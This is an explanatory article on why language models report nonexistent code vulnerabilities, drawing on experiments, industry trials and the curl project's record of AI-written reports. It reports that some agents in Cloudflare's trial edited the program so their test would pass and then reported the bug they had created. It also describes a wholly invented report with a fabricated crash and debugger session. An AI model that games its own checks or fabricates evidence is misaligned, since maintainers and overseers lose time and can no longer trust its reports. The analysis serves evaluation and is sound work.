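Under either interpretation, models should flag a function less often when asked "Is there a vulnerability in this function?" than when asked a question naming both answers, and more often when asked "Is this function safe?" These predictions would need testing on code.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, studied models acting as judges, which is closer to code review. They asked 14 models to judge toxicity, truthfulness and grammar, and to detect responses that would help someone do something prohibited. They asked each question in two opposite versions, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic, so a consistent judge would answer "yes" to exactly one.

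Every model sometimes contradicted itself. The contradiction rate averaged 5.7% for GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, and 66% for the smallest LLaMA model. LLaMA models leaned slightly towards "yes", OpenAI's models leaned slightly towards "no", and the Qwen models were mixed. The direction also depended on the task, with models agreeing more on questions about grammar and toxicity and rejecting more on questions about truthfulness and prohibited help.

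These leanings towards "yes" or "no" are too small to explain much over-reporting. None of the LLaMA or OpenAI models leaned by more than 2.5 points in either direction, whereas asking for violations raised the false-positive rate on patched functions by about 20 points. The OpenAI models in this test leaned slightly towards "no", and if GPT-5.2 does too, that lean would not explain why it flagged most patched functions. However, the direction of the lean depends on the task, so only a test on code could settle which way models lean when looking for bugs.

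### No room for "nothing found"

Gloaguen and colleagues came closest to testing whether models need to be told that finding no bug is acceptable. They took 200 Python projects in which someone had already fixed a reported bug, gave coding agents the old bug report, and checked whether the agents left the code unchanged, not counting edits to tests and documentation. The table shows how often two agents did so.

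| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking the agents to reproduce the bug made no difference to Claude and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Only the version that allowed them to report that the bug was gone helped. Claude acknowledged that the bug was already fixed about equally often under the last two instructions, in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs. Under the first of these, it must therefore have edited the code in at least 14% of runs despite acknowledging that the bug was gone. (A language model classified the runs, with some errors.)

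This result is evidence that a missing option can cause unnecessary work even when the model understands the code. But besides adding an option, the last instruction raised the possibility that the bug was gone, while the one before it repeated the false premise by telling the agent to "fix the issue". The experiment also measured edits, and an agent that tidies up code might not report a vulnerability in it.

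The option to do nothing also made both agents less likely to change some faulty code, as well as sound code. In 150 other runs, the projects contained a failed fix by a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Claude wrongly left it alone 71% of the time with only the bug report and 81% with the option added, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 77% to 94%. But the agents' repair rate didn't fall on the original bugs, which nobody had tried to fix. The option seems to do more harm when a partial fix hides the bug than when the bug is easy to reproduce.

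The models tested by Shahriar and colleagues could always answer "safe", so a missing option can't explain those results on vulnerabilities. Other parts of an answer format may still encourage fault-finding. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, ran the experiment that Farrag later repeated on newer models. They gave five models the same three kinds of prompt, asking whether each program met its requirement. In the fullest prompt, the model could answer "yes" and had to explain and fix the program only if it answered "no".

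On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when asked for a verdict alone, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% when it had to offer a fix too. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rates were 26%, 23% and 34%. Asking for an explanation had mixed effects, but also asking for a fix raised the rate in four of the five models. Farrag's finding that many supposedly correct programs had real defects suggests these rates are too high, but every prompt was tested on the same mislabeled programs.

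The explanations also sometimes contradicted the verdicts. GPT-4o did this 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that its explanation supported, which is hard to explain as misreading the code. Gemini usually made the opposite error, accepting a program while describing a fault in it, so the format doesn't bias every model in the same direction.

### Training that rewards finding errors

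If training rewards a model for every bug it names, it may learn to name bugs that don't exist. OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, is an early test of this idea (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated several critiques of each altered program. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the ratings and used its predictions as the reward for CriticGPT.

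CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than ChatGPT and made fewer false or trivial complaints, though still many more than human reviewers. Most of the programs in its training contained an inserted bug, which might have taught it to expect one every time. It probably made fewer such complaints than ChatGPT because the contractors' instructions called for accurate critiques without nitpicking. Rewarding a model for finding errors doesn't have to cause over-reporting if the reward also falls when the model invents them.

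The work also showed the familiar trade-off between catching bugs and inventing them. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. OpenAI could adjust the balance after training by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

score = predicted rating + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and include more false ones. The search also forced the model to start each new comment by quoting a passage to criticise, which gave it little opportunity to say that the rest of the code was fine.

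Newer evidence is less direct. Gloaguen and colleagues blame the unnecessary edits on training dominated by tasks that require a change, but they didn't test this by training a model. Zhao and colleagues did train a small model, and their experiment is evidence that training can change how likely a model is to rate patched code as riskier than the original. It doesn't establish that training caused the over-reporting in commercial models, whose makers haven't published comparable experiments.

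### Failing to follow the code

A model can report a bug that isn't there because it misunderstands the program. The invented arguments about FreeBSD's patched length check are consistent with this, and so are the ratings in which models judged patched functions riskier than the originals.

Shahriar and colleagues found that context affected models most when the code was hardest to judge. They divided 14 types of vulnerability into those with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice, and those that require following the program's state, such as using memory after freeing it. Changing the supposed author moved recall by an average of 17.0 points for the second group and 8.6 for the first, and a supposed earlier verdict moved it by 16.8 and 10.5 points. Models already caught most of the easily recognised flaws, which left less room for an increase. The figures also cover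 only vulnerable functions. Still, they suggest that models rely more on the wording when they can tell less from the code, so better understanding of code could reduce false reports that look like affirmation bias.

The runs where agents edited code that was already fixed give a rough idea of how often misunderstanding is involved. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the bug report, it acknowledged that the bug was gone in 91% of the runs where it left the code alone, but in only 26% of the runs where it made unnecessary edits.

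In some of those runs, the agent may have failed because it didn't check for the bug, rather than because it misunderstood the code. Claude tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 42.5% of runs when given only the bug report, but in 81.5% when the instruction told it to reproduce the bug and allowed it to report that the bug was gone. An agent that assumes the bug exists has less reason to check, so that assumption can cause a failure that looks like misreading.

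When the researchers added a test showing that the bug was fixed, Claude left the code alone 73% of the time, up from 65%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so 70% of the time, up from 60.5%. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was 61.5% at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, a gap that could be due to chance. If the agents had mainly needed more time to understand the code, the extra effort should have helped more.

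### An experiment to separate the causes

A direct test would give the same models the same patched functions under four conditions. Half the prompts would read "Find the vulnerability in this function" and half "Is there a vulnerability in this function?" With each wording, half the answer forms would have spaces only for the flaw's type, location and cause, and half would also have a box for "no flaw found". The box should be in the form because adding a sentence such as "if there is no flaw, say so" to the instruction would also weaken the premise that the function has a flaw.

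If models accept the premise that there is a bug, "find" should raise the false-positive rate with or without the box. If they lack a way to report nothing, adding the box should lower the rate and remove most of the difference between the two wordings. If they misread the code, neither change should matter much, and the models should flag largely the same functions in all four conditions. The experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because it never combined the order to edit with permission to do nothing.

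Several additions would make the test more informative:

- The vulnerable version of each function would show whether a change affected discrimination or only the threshold.
- A sentence such as "I think this code is sound" or "I think this code has a flaw", added to otherwise identical prompts, would test for sycophancy.
- A separate question about whether the patch fixed the original flaw would help to identify misreading. A model that answers correctly but still reports that flaw when told to find one has understood the code.

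Experts or working exploits would also have to confirm that the patched functions contain no other flaws. With the 435 patched functions in PrimeVul's test set, the estimate of how much the box changes the effect of the wording would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, assuming independent runs and a false-positive rate near 50%. Using the same functions in every condition would probably reduce that margin.

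To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same code-review tasks, with bug-free programs making up a large share of one copy's examples and almost none of the other's. Changing the prompts alone could not isolate this effect.

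## Trials on real software, with and without a checking step

Trials on real software are closer to a maintainer's experience than tests on matched pairs are. They can usually measure only precision, because nobody knows in advance how many flaws a working project contains.

### Eleven web applications

*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports a trial by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software. Semgrep had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) and OpenAI's Codex (running o4-mini), search 11 open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. Each agent received 66 requests, one for each of six kinds of vulnerability in each application.

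The request presupposed that the code had real vulnerabilities. It was written as if by a core developer, who said, "It's been reported to me that there are several" vulnerabilities of the given kind. The developer asked the agent to find them all, explain "why they are real security vulnerabilities I should care about", and fix them.

Semgrep's researchers went through all 445 findings by hand and tried out most of them on the running applications.

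| Kind of vulnerability | Claude Code, real findings | Codex, real findings |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a login or permission check | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Opening another user's records by changing an identifier | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Reaching files outside the intended folder | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
| Making the server send requests for an attacker | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
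| Running a script in another user's browser | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
| All | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

Semgrep calls these shares "true positive rates", which usually means recall, but they are precision. The premise was evidently false in many of the requests. For example, the agents found only two real SQL injections, so at least nine of the 11 applications had no known SQL injection.

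The wording can't explain everything. Codex got the same requests as Claude Code and reported about a third as many findings. It named five SQL injections in all, so it reported none for at least six applications, even though the user had said there were several. Precision also depended heavily on the code. All ten of Claude Code's findings about access to other users' records were real in one application, and none of seven were in another. Semgrep's researchers think the agents did badly on injection flaws because they lost track of data as it moved between the server and the browser or through several layers of the program. That problem would produce false reports under any wording. Without a neutral version of the request for comparison, nobody can say how many of the 378 false findings came from the premise.

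Many of them were the milder kind of over-reporting. The agents often advised rewriting a database query in a safer form when the query was already safe, which does no harm. Some of their other fixes broke working code.

The researchers also ran one request three times on each of three applications. On one application, the three identical runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. All ten findings of that kind in the same application had proved real in the main trial, so the variation may be due more to missed flaws than to invented ones.

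On three of the applications, including the one with ten real flaws, Claude Code's built-in security review command produced a single finding. The command is meant for reviewing recent changes, not whole projects, so this isn't a fair test of wording. But it does show that a different instruction can make the same agent report almost nothing and so miss real flaws.

### Two files with a known flaw

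For its next trial, *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models the exact request "find the vulnerability in this file". It used two files in which Claude Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities, one from OpenBSD and one from FreeBSD. The FreeBSD file contains the function with the 128-byte buffer from the previous tests. Semgrep ran each model eight times on each file, for 80 runs in all. The counts below are sums of Semgrep's run-by-run scores.

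| Model | Right function first | Right function, after a different bug | Something else | Empty or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| All | 3 | 18 | 53 | 6 |

Both files contained a vulnerability, so the premise was true this time. But in 71 of the 74 runs that produced an answer, the model's first finding wasn't the known flaw.

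Some of those 71 first findings may have been real bugs. Semgrep checked only whether an answer matched the known flaw, and didn't test whether the other reported bugs were real. Both files come from large, old systems in which people have since found more bugs, including two in the same part of FreeBSD.

The scores also don't show whether any run on a whole file concluded that nothing was wrong, because Semgrep had no category for that answer. Semgrep defined a "miss" on the OpenBSD file as naming a different function. But Gemini still got eight misses when the models saw only the function that contained the flaw, so the label probably covered other kinds of answer too. The scoring relied partly on keywords, and one DeepSeek answer about the single function got full marks for mentioning every part of the flaw, although it ended with "The code is safe." That answer was wrong, but in at least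 this case a model rejected the premise of "find the vulnerability".

When shown only the relevant function, the models got at least partial credit for the known flaw in 67 of 80 runs. Semgrep didn't test the patched functions, so some of that success may only reflect a readiness to report flaws. Fort had earlier tested both versions of the FreeBSD function, and models that always flagged the original also flagged the patched one in most runs. Semgrep, which sells conventional analysis software, recommends using such analysis to pick out suspicious places before a model looks at them.

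### Anthropic's search and its checks

Mythos Preview found both vulnerabilities after a request much like Semgrep's. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe Anthropic's procedure:

1. The model rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, and the search starts with the highest-rated files.
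2. An agent gets the source code and a working copy of the program, cut off from the internet. Its prompt amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program", with a particular file to focus on.
3. The agent reads the code, forms suspicions and runs the program to test them. It ends either by reporting that there is no bug or by submitting a bug report with steps that reproduce the problem.
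4. Another copy of the model gets the report, with the question "Can you please confirm if it's real and interesting?"
5. People check the most serious findings before Anthropic sends them to maintainers.

The search prompt presupposes a flaw, but the agent can test its suspicions and finish without finding one, as it often seems to have done. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD led to several dozen findings, so most runs must have ended with no bug, a repeat of a known finding or a report that failed the checks.

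The word "confirm" encourages a yes, and the same model does the search and answers the question. But the question is about one specific claim, which the model can check against the code. Carlini and colleagues use this checking step mainly to remove bugs that are real but trivial.

Most of the protection against invented flaws comes from running the program. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, partly because a tool called AddressSanitizer can detect them. The tool adds checks that stop a program with an error message if it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Suppose an agent claims that `memcpy` overflows the buffer in `set_name`, the correct function from the first section. To prove it, the agent needs an input that causes the overflow. A 40-character name only makes the function return −1, so the claim fails. In the version with the faulty check, a 32-character name makes `memcpy`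 write one byte too many, and AddressSanitizer stops the program at that line.

Using this method with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 bug reports, all of which proved real. In Semgrep's trial, the same model put something other than the known flaw first in all 16 runs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 112 reports are what remained after checking, whereas Semgrep counted every run. But they show that raw answers to a question that presupposes a bug may reveal little about the reports that reach a maintainer.

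### How many of Anthropic's findings hold up

Carlini and colleagues also found that contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating on 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. The 89% does not measure how many of the reports were real.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives later figures on whether findings were real. By late May, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% valid but only 62.4% high or critical. Nearly a third of the valid findings were therefore less serious than the model had said, a mild form of over-reporting that reproducing a crash can't rule out.

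On Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, 94.2% of the 6,376 findings reviewed by November 2, across all severities, were valid. The models had produced 37,966 candidates by then. The 94.2% rate can't be applied to the other 31,590, because the firms review the findings that look most serious first, and the candidates include every crash and hypothesis the models put forward, before any sorting. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, and it warns that these may include false positives.

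The definition of "valid" in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) is also generous, since it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. A maintainer might well consider reports of either a waste of time.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, doubts the confirmed share. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he points out that Anthropic's public list of findings then had 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones. These counts are weak evidence of false reports, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it duplicates a known issue or when someone edits its details, and fixes take time. His comparison of severity ratings is more informative. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers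 gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Garrity also cites a scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stenberg (2026) described the scan from the maintainers' side in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Of the five findings, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to contradict a rate based on thousands, but results on a particular project can be much worse than the 94% average.

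### Why a noisy search can be worth it

A search that over-reports can be sensible if a good check follows it. The check examines only what the search has flagged, so it can remove false reports but can't recover flaws that the search missed. This is a reason to set a low threshold for the search and a strict one for the check.

In the earlier example of 10,000 functions, 20 of them flawed, the lowered threshold (84% recall, 30% false-positive rate) gave 17 true reports and 2,994 false ones. Suppose someone then tests every report, and the test keeps 90% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones (both figures are invented for the example). About 15 true reports and 60 false ones would remain.

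The same result follows from multiplying ratios:

true ÷ false reports = (20 ÷ 9,980) × (84% ÷ 30%) × (90% ÷ 2%) ≈ 0.25

The first ratio is the number of flawed functions for each sound one. The next two are how many times more likely the search and the check are to flag flawed code than sound code. A search that flags sound code nearly as readily as flawed code does little to raise the odds that a flagged function is flawed. Here the search multiplies those odds by only 2.8, and the check multiplies them by 45.

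| Procedure | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy search alone | 17 | 2,994 | 0.6% |
| Strict search alone | 3 | 50 | 6% |
| Noisy search, check keeps 2% of false reports | 15 | 60 | 20% |
| Noisy search, check keeps 50% of false reports | 15 | 1,497 | 1% |

The noisy search with a good check finds five times as many flaws as the strict search and produces only slightly more false reports. At ten minutes per report, a person would need about 500 hours to read everything the noisy search produced, but under 13 hours to read the reports that passed the check.

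The last row shows what happens if the check isn't independent of the search. The 2% has to hold for the sound functions that the search flagged, which are the ones that look most suspicious. A checker that makes few mistakes on ordinary code may make many on these, especially if it's the same model with the same information. In the extreme case, it repeats every mistake the search made and removes no false reports.

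### AISLE's scanner and a rerun

AISLE built a scanner that relies on this division of labour, and Fort's *System Over Model* reports what the scanner found. A model first writes a short briefing on each file, covering where outside data enters and how large the buffers are. In another request, a model uses the briefing to look for bugs. A model then reviews each finding in several rounds and can search the rest of the project for relevant code. In a final request, a model settles unclear cases. The scanner never runs the code.

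Fort ran the scanner with each of six models on the FreeBSD file that contains the overflow, three times on the unpatched version and three times on the patched version. GPT-OSS-20b had flagged the patched function every time when he asked it directly, but with the scanner it didn't report the old flaw in any of the three patched runs. It also missed the real flaw in one of the three unpatched runs, which it hadn't done before. Qwen3 32B missed it in two. There were too few runs to tell whether the review made the models better at distinguishing flawed code from patched code or only made them less likely to report a flaw.

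Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of findings passed the review, though Fort acknowledges that passing doesn't make a finding correct. He ranked them by confidence and examined only the top 30 to 40 more closely, with help from coding assistants. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, but Fort doesn't say how many were false. He has the same commercial interest here as in his earlier tests.

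An independent rerun provides the missing number, though for other models. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the vulnerable one, using two open-weight models small enough to run at home.

| Model | Candidates | Accepted after review | Left after the extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 30 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 173 | 21 | 4 |

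All 30 of Gemma's accepted findings had passed several rounds of review, but when Clearbluejar read each one against the source code, only one was a real defect, a deadlock in which the program waits forever for itself. Gemma had also identified the known overflow but dismissed it, citing a length check that doesn't exist in the code. GPT-OSS-20b passed the overflow on to the review, but two of three rounds came out uncertain, so the scanner dropped it.

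Both misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the vulnerable file, Gemma found the overflow in all 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 repeated reviews. But a maintainer would still have had to find the overflow among some 20 or 30 false reports. Asking the same model the same kind of question several times removed most of the candidates, but the remaining ones were still not trustworthy.

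For the extra check in the last column, the model had to trace each finding back to a point where outside data enters the program, look up the functions that call the suspect code, and reject the finding if an attacker couldn't reach that code. The models were the same as before, so the improvement must have come from the new question and the additional code. A check can therefore be partly independent of the search even if one model does both.

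The filter also kept the known overflow in all five trials when clearbluejar added it to the input. But not all the reports it kept were real bugs. Clearbluejar describes them as cases where an attacker can reach the code but some limit makes it harmless, and it isn't clear whether the deadlock was still among them. Clearbluejar teaches a paid course on building such systems and so has a reason to stress the improvement, but the published numbers on false reports reflect poorly on the original scanner.

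### Checks that repeat the mistake

A model checking a reported flaw can assume the flaw is real, just as a model searching for flaws can assume there is one to find. Kosman (2025), in *Vulnhalla*, gives an example from the security company CyberArk. A scanner had flagged a short C program because the size of a `memcpy` depended on the source of the data instead of the destination. The program was safe because its input could never be longer than the destination. ChatGPT-5.1 could answer "Bug", "Not a bug" or "Unknown", and was told not to call anything a bug unless it was clearly unsafe. It was given the whole program but still confirmed the scanner's alert.

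Kosman argues that the prompt led the model to confirm that the pattern was present, which it was, when the question should have been whether the input could ever be too long. To fix this, he has the model first state where each buffer is declared, how large it is and whether that size changes, much like the evidence-first prompt for code smells. This was a single program, but it shows that offering neutral answer choices can fail to make up for asking the wrong question.

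The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare writes in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. The article gives no counts to support this, but Cloudflare's engineers designed their system around it. They deliberately let the search over-report, then have a separate agent try to disprove each finding. This agent has a different prompt and can't report flaws of its own. In their experience, this setup worked much better than telling one agent to be careful.

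Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that the search had produced 20,799 candidates by June, of which about 12,057 survived an initial check. A different company's model or a different version then judges the survivors again, so that the two stages use different models. After adding findings from another system and removing duplicates and low-risk cases, the engineers had 7,245 findings to pass on to development teams. These had passed the filters, but people had not confirmed that they were flaws. Cloudflare sells protection against attacks on websites, and it had early access to Mythos Preview as a partner of Anthropic.

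The most useful part of the Cloudflare article covers how proofs of bugs go wrong. Agents sometimes edited the program so that their test would succeed, then reported the bug they had just created. Others wrote tests that proved something trivial, such as that a function for running commands runs commands. A crash also proves little if the test causes it by passing `set_name` a null pointer that no caller in the program would pass.

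Cloudflare's engineers therefore run every test against an untouched copy of the code. They also make the search agent state who the attacker is and what that person shouldn't be able to do before it can report anything. However, if an agent finishes without a finding, the system marks the run as "shallow" and sends the task back for another try, since an empty result often means that something crashed. Retrying probably recovers some missed flaws, but it also gives an agent more than one chance to invent a flaw in sound code, so the system depends even more on the check.

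### Flaws that don't cause a crash

Suppose 8 of the 17 flaws found in the worked example can't cause a crash. A check that accepts only crashes as proof will discard all 8, yet its precision will still look excellent.

Access to other users' records is a flaw of this kind. If a shop's website shows one customer another customer's order, the program runs normally and AddressSanitizer has nothing to detect. A tester can reproduce the behaviour by logging in as one customer and requesting the other's order. But whether it's a flaw depends on who is supposed to see the order, which the code may not specify. Semgrep's researchers found in 2025 that many such reports looked correct until they tested them.

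Models have become much more precise on these flaws since then. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) scored models against human-reviewed findings from four projects, 144 of which were real. Precision ranged from 68% to 89%, compared with 22% for Claude Code in 2025, although the projects and scoring were different. Recall was low, at 7% to 38%. An earlier round, in Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive*, produced similar results, with precision of 68% to 91% and recall of 19% to 25%.

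Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, where it had a precision of 80% and found 20 of the 144 flaws. Its rank among the models means little, because Semgrep used a more flexible method to match Mythos's findings to the known flaws than it used for the other models, and the product searches for many kinds of flaw at once. Semgrep acknowledges that it has an interest in the comparison because it sells a competing system, which it left out of the main tables.

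The newer models' main failing on this kind of flaw was that they missed most instances of it. The surrounding system made a large difference, with GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varying by a factor of 6.5 across three systems. But a model can't determine by running the code whether a shop meant to let its staff see every order, so someone has to ask the people who maintain the code.

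## The curl project's record of AI-written vulnerability reports

One of the fullest public records of the vulnerability reports that maintainers receive comes from curl, the data-transfer program that Mythos Preview scanned. Other software can include it as a library, libcurl. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, estimates that phones, cars, televisions and servers contain about 30 billion copies. The program has about 180,000 lines of C, a language in which small mistakes can corrupt memory. Stenberg has been writing about AI-written security reports since January 2024, but he publishes figures at irregular intervals and doesn't always count the same thing.

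*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project handles each report. A team of seven maintainers receives it, and one usually replies within an hour. Several then study the claim, run any test that came with it and question the reporter. Most reports fail at this stage, which takes hours to days. If the flaw is real, the team agrees on its severity, writes a fix and publishes an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Security reports take priority over all other work, so a false one delays bug fixes and new features.

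### A report in which nothing was real

On May 4, 2025, curl received a seemingly serious report through HackerOne, the website where it took reports and paid rewards. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, a user called evilginx (2025) claimed that a hostile server could crash curl and perhaps run code on the victim's machine. HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages, sends many streams of data over one connection. In the supposed attack, the server told curl that streams 3 and 7 depended on each other, and this loop corrupted curl's memory.

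The evidence looked thorough. It included server code, a script to launch the attack, and a session in GDB, a debugger that can pause a program and display its memory. The session showed curl crashing in the function `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, with `0x4141414141414141` in one of the processor's registers. The byte `0x41` represents the letter A, which the server code sent in long runs, so the value suggested that the attacker's data had overwritten memory.

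But curl has no function of that name, so the debugger session must have been invented too. In his FOSDEM conference talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) said that the crash did not happen and that nothing in the report was real. He also admitted wasting far too much time on the report, according to Brockmeier's (2026) account of the talk, *Open source security in spite of AI*.

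The clues in the text are easy to see in hindsight. The debugger's output appears under the heading "Expected Output", as if nobody had run the attack. The server patch labels the two versions of a file `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, which look like placeholders. The impact summary is only the number 1. *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone*, a social media post about the same report, points out that it would convince non-experts and that its vague instructions made it impossible to reproduce.

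The experiments on patched code can't measure this kind of failure, because they always gave the model a real function to judge. The models that flagged FreeBSD's patched function misread an existing check, whereas whoever produced the HTTP/3 report may not have shown the model any of curl's code.

### From the first complaint to the end of the bounty

The table puts together figures from Stenberg's posts and talks. The slop percentages are his estimates.

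| Period | Reports received | Slop | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | 415 in all | At least 2 reports | 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | About 2 a week | About 20% | About 5% |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | No figure | No figure |
| Early 2026, before the bounty's end | No figure | 30% to 70% | 3% to 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | No longer a problem | 15% to 16% |
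| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | No figure | No figure |
| One week in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Practically none | No figure |

Stenberg made his first complaint in January 2024 in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, which describes two reports. One claimed that details of an unpublished vulnerability had leaked, and its sender said he had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Stenberg closed it quickly. The other described a buffer overflow in good English and proposed a fix. He spent 19 minutes reading the code three times without finding the overflow, then asked the reporter where it was. The replies contained more made-up claims, and he closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the replies but couldn't be sure.

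Bogus reports were common before that. Of the first 415 reports, 64 described vulnerabilities and 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The other 274 (66%) were neither. Stenberg compared them to the most stupid spam emails because they took little time to recognise. AI made bad reports look competent, so they were no longer quick to recognise.

Two days after the HTTP/3 report arrived, Stenberg announced that reporters would have to say whether they had used AI and that curl would ban anyone who sent slop. He added, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that he had yet to see a valid report made with AI help. Neither measure worked for long, because reporters stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports and a banned user could open a new account the next day.

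In July 2025, Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of submissions were AI slop and a twentieth were genuine vulnerabilities. It's unclear how many of the remaining three quarters came from AI. His public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* (bagder, 2025), leaves out several reports that he found highly suspicious. When Stenberg (2025) posted a chart of yearly totals that December, a reader remarked that reports had risen steeply even without the 35 marked as likely slop. Stenberg replied that slop is very hard to assess. He suspected that AI had misled many people who then wrote up its claims in their own words.

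That may be why his estimate was so much higher by February 2026, at 30% to 70%. Slop could also have become more common, and the wide range suggests he didn't have a firm count.

Stenberg blamed the bounty money. The program offered $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, which gave reporters a reason to call every flaw critical. In January 2026, Stenberg announced that the bounty would end at the end of the month. It had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, but the share of reports that were confirmed had fallen from over 15% to below 5%. From February 1, curl stopped paying for reports and took them through GitHub, the site that hosts its code, instead of HackerOne.

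### Back on HackerOne without payments

On February 4, Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. A few weeks later, he wrote that the number of reports had fallen substantially, but he couldn't tell whether this was because the bounty had ended or because reporters hadn't found the new address yet.

On March 1, curl went back to HackerOne because GitHub emailed the full text of each confidential report to the team, offered no way to publish rejected reports and had no labels for marking slop. The project did not resume payments, and under its current policy it never offers rewards for vulnerabilities.

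The reports came back, and they were better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%. That share is more than three times the 2025 figure, so the number of confirmed vulnerabilities per month was at least six times as high as in 2025.

At curl, precision rose along with the number of reports. A lower threshold for reporting flaws can't explain this, because it would have reduced precision. More people searching could explain the larger number of reports, but for precision to rise too, the tools must have improved, reporters must have started checking results before sending them, or the less careful reporters must have left.

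Some of the new findings were important. In early October, Stenberg (2026) announced that the next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including curl's first high-severity one since 2023. The maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports throughout July because they needed a rest, but the relief was temporary. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter, *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026), that about ten new reports were arriving each day.

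In response to that surge, curl has also asked people since October 26 to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub. Only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the change won't reduce the work per report but may spread it among more people. Each claim gets a label while anyone can comment on it. The maintainers then replace the label with a severity or with "none", which means they will treat the issue as an ordinary bug (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*).

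### Real bugs reported as vulnerabilities

In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that slop had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI. He described the reports as typically accurate, far too long, and often accompanied by a test that reproduced the problem. He said their main weakness was confusion between bugs and vulnerabilities, which is also a weakness of human reporters.

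A typical report of this kind describes a strange sequence of calls or combination of options that makes libcurl misbehave. The misbehaviour is real, but no application is likely to do this. If one did, the problem would occur every time and its developers would notice at once. This is the milder kind of over-reporting, like the complaint about the missing null check in `set_name`.

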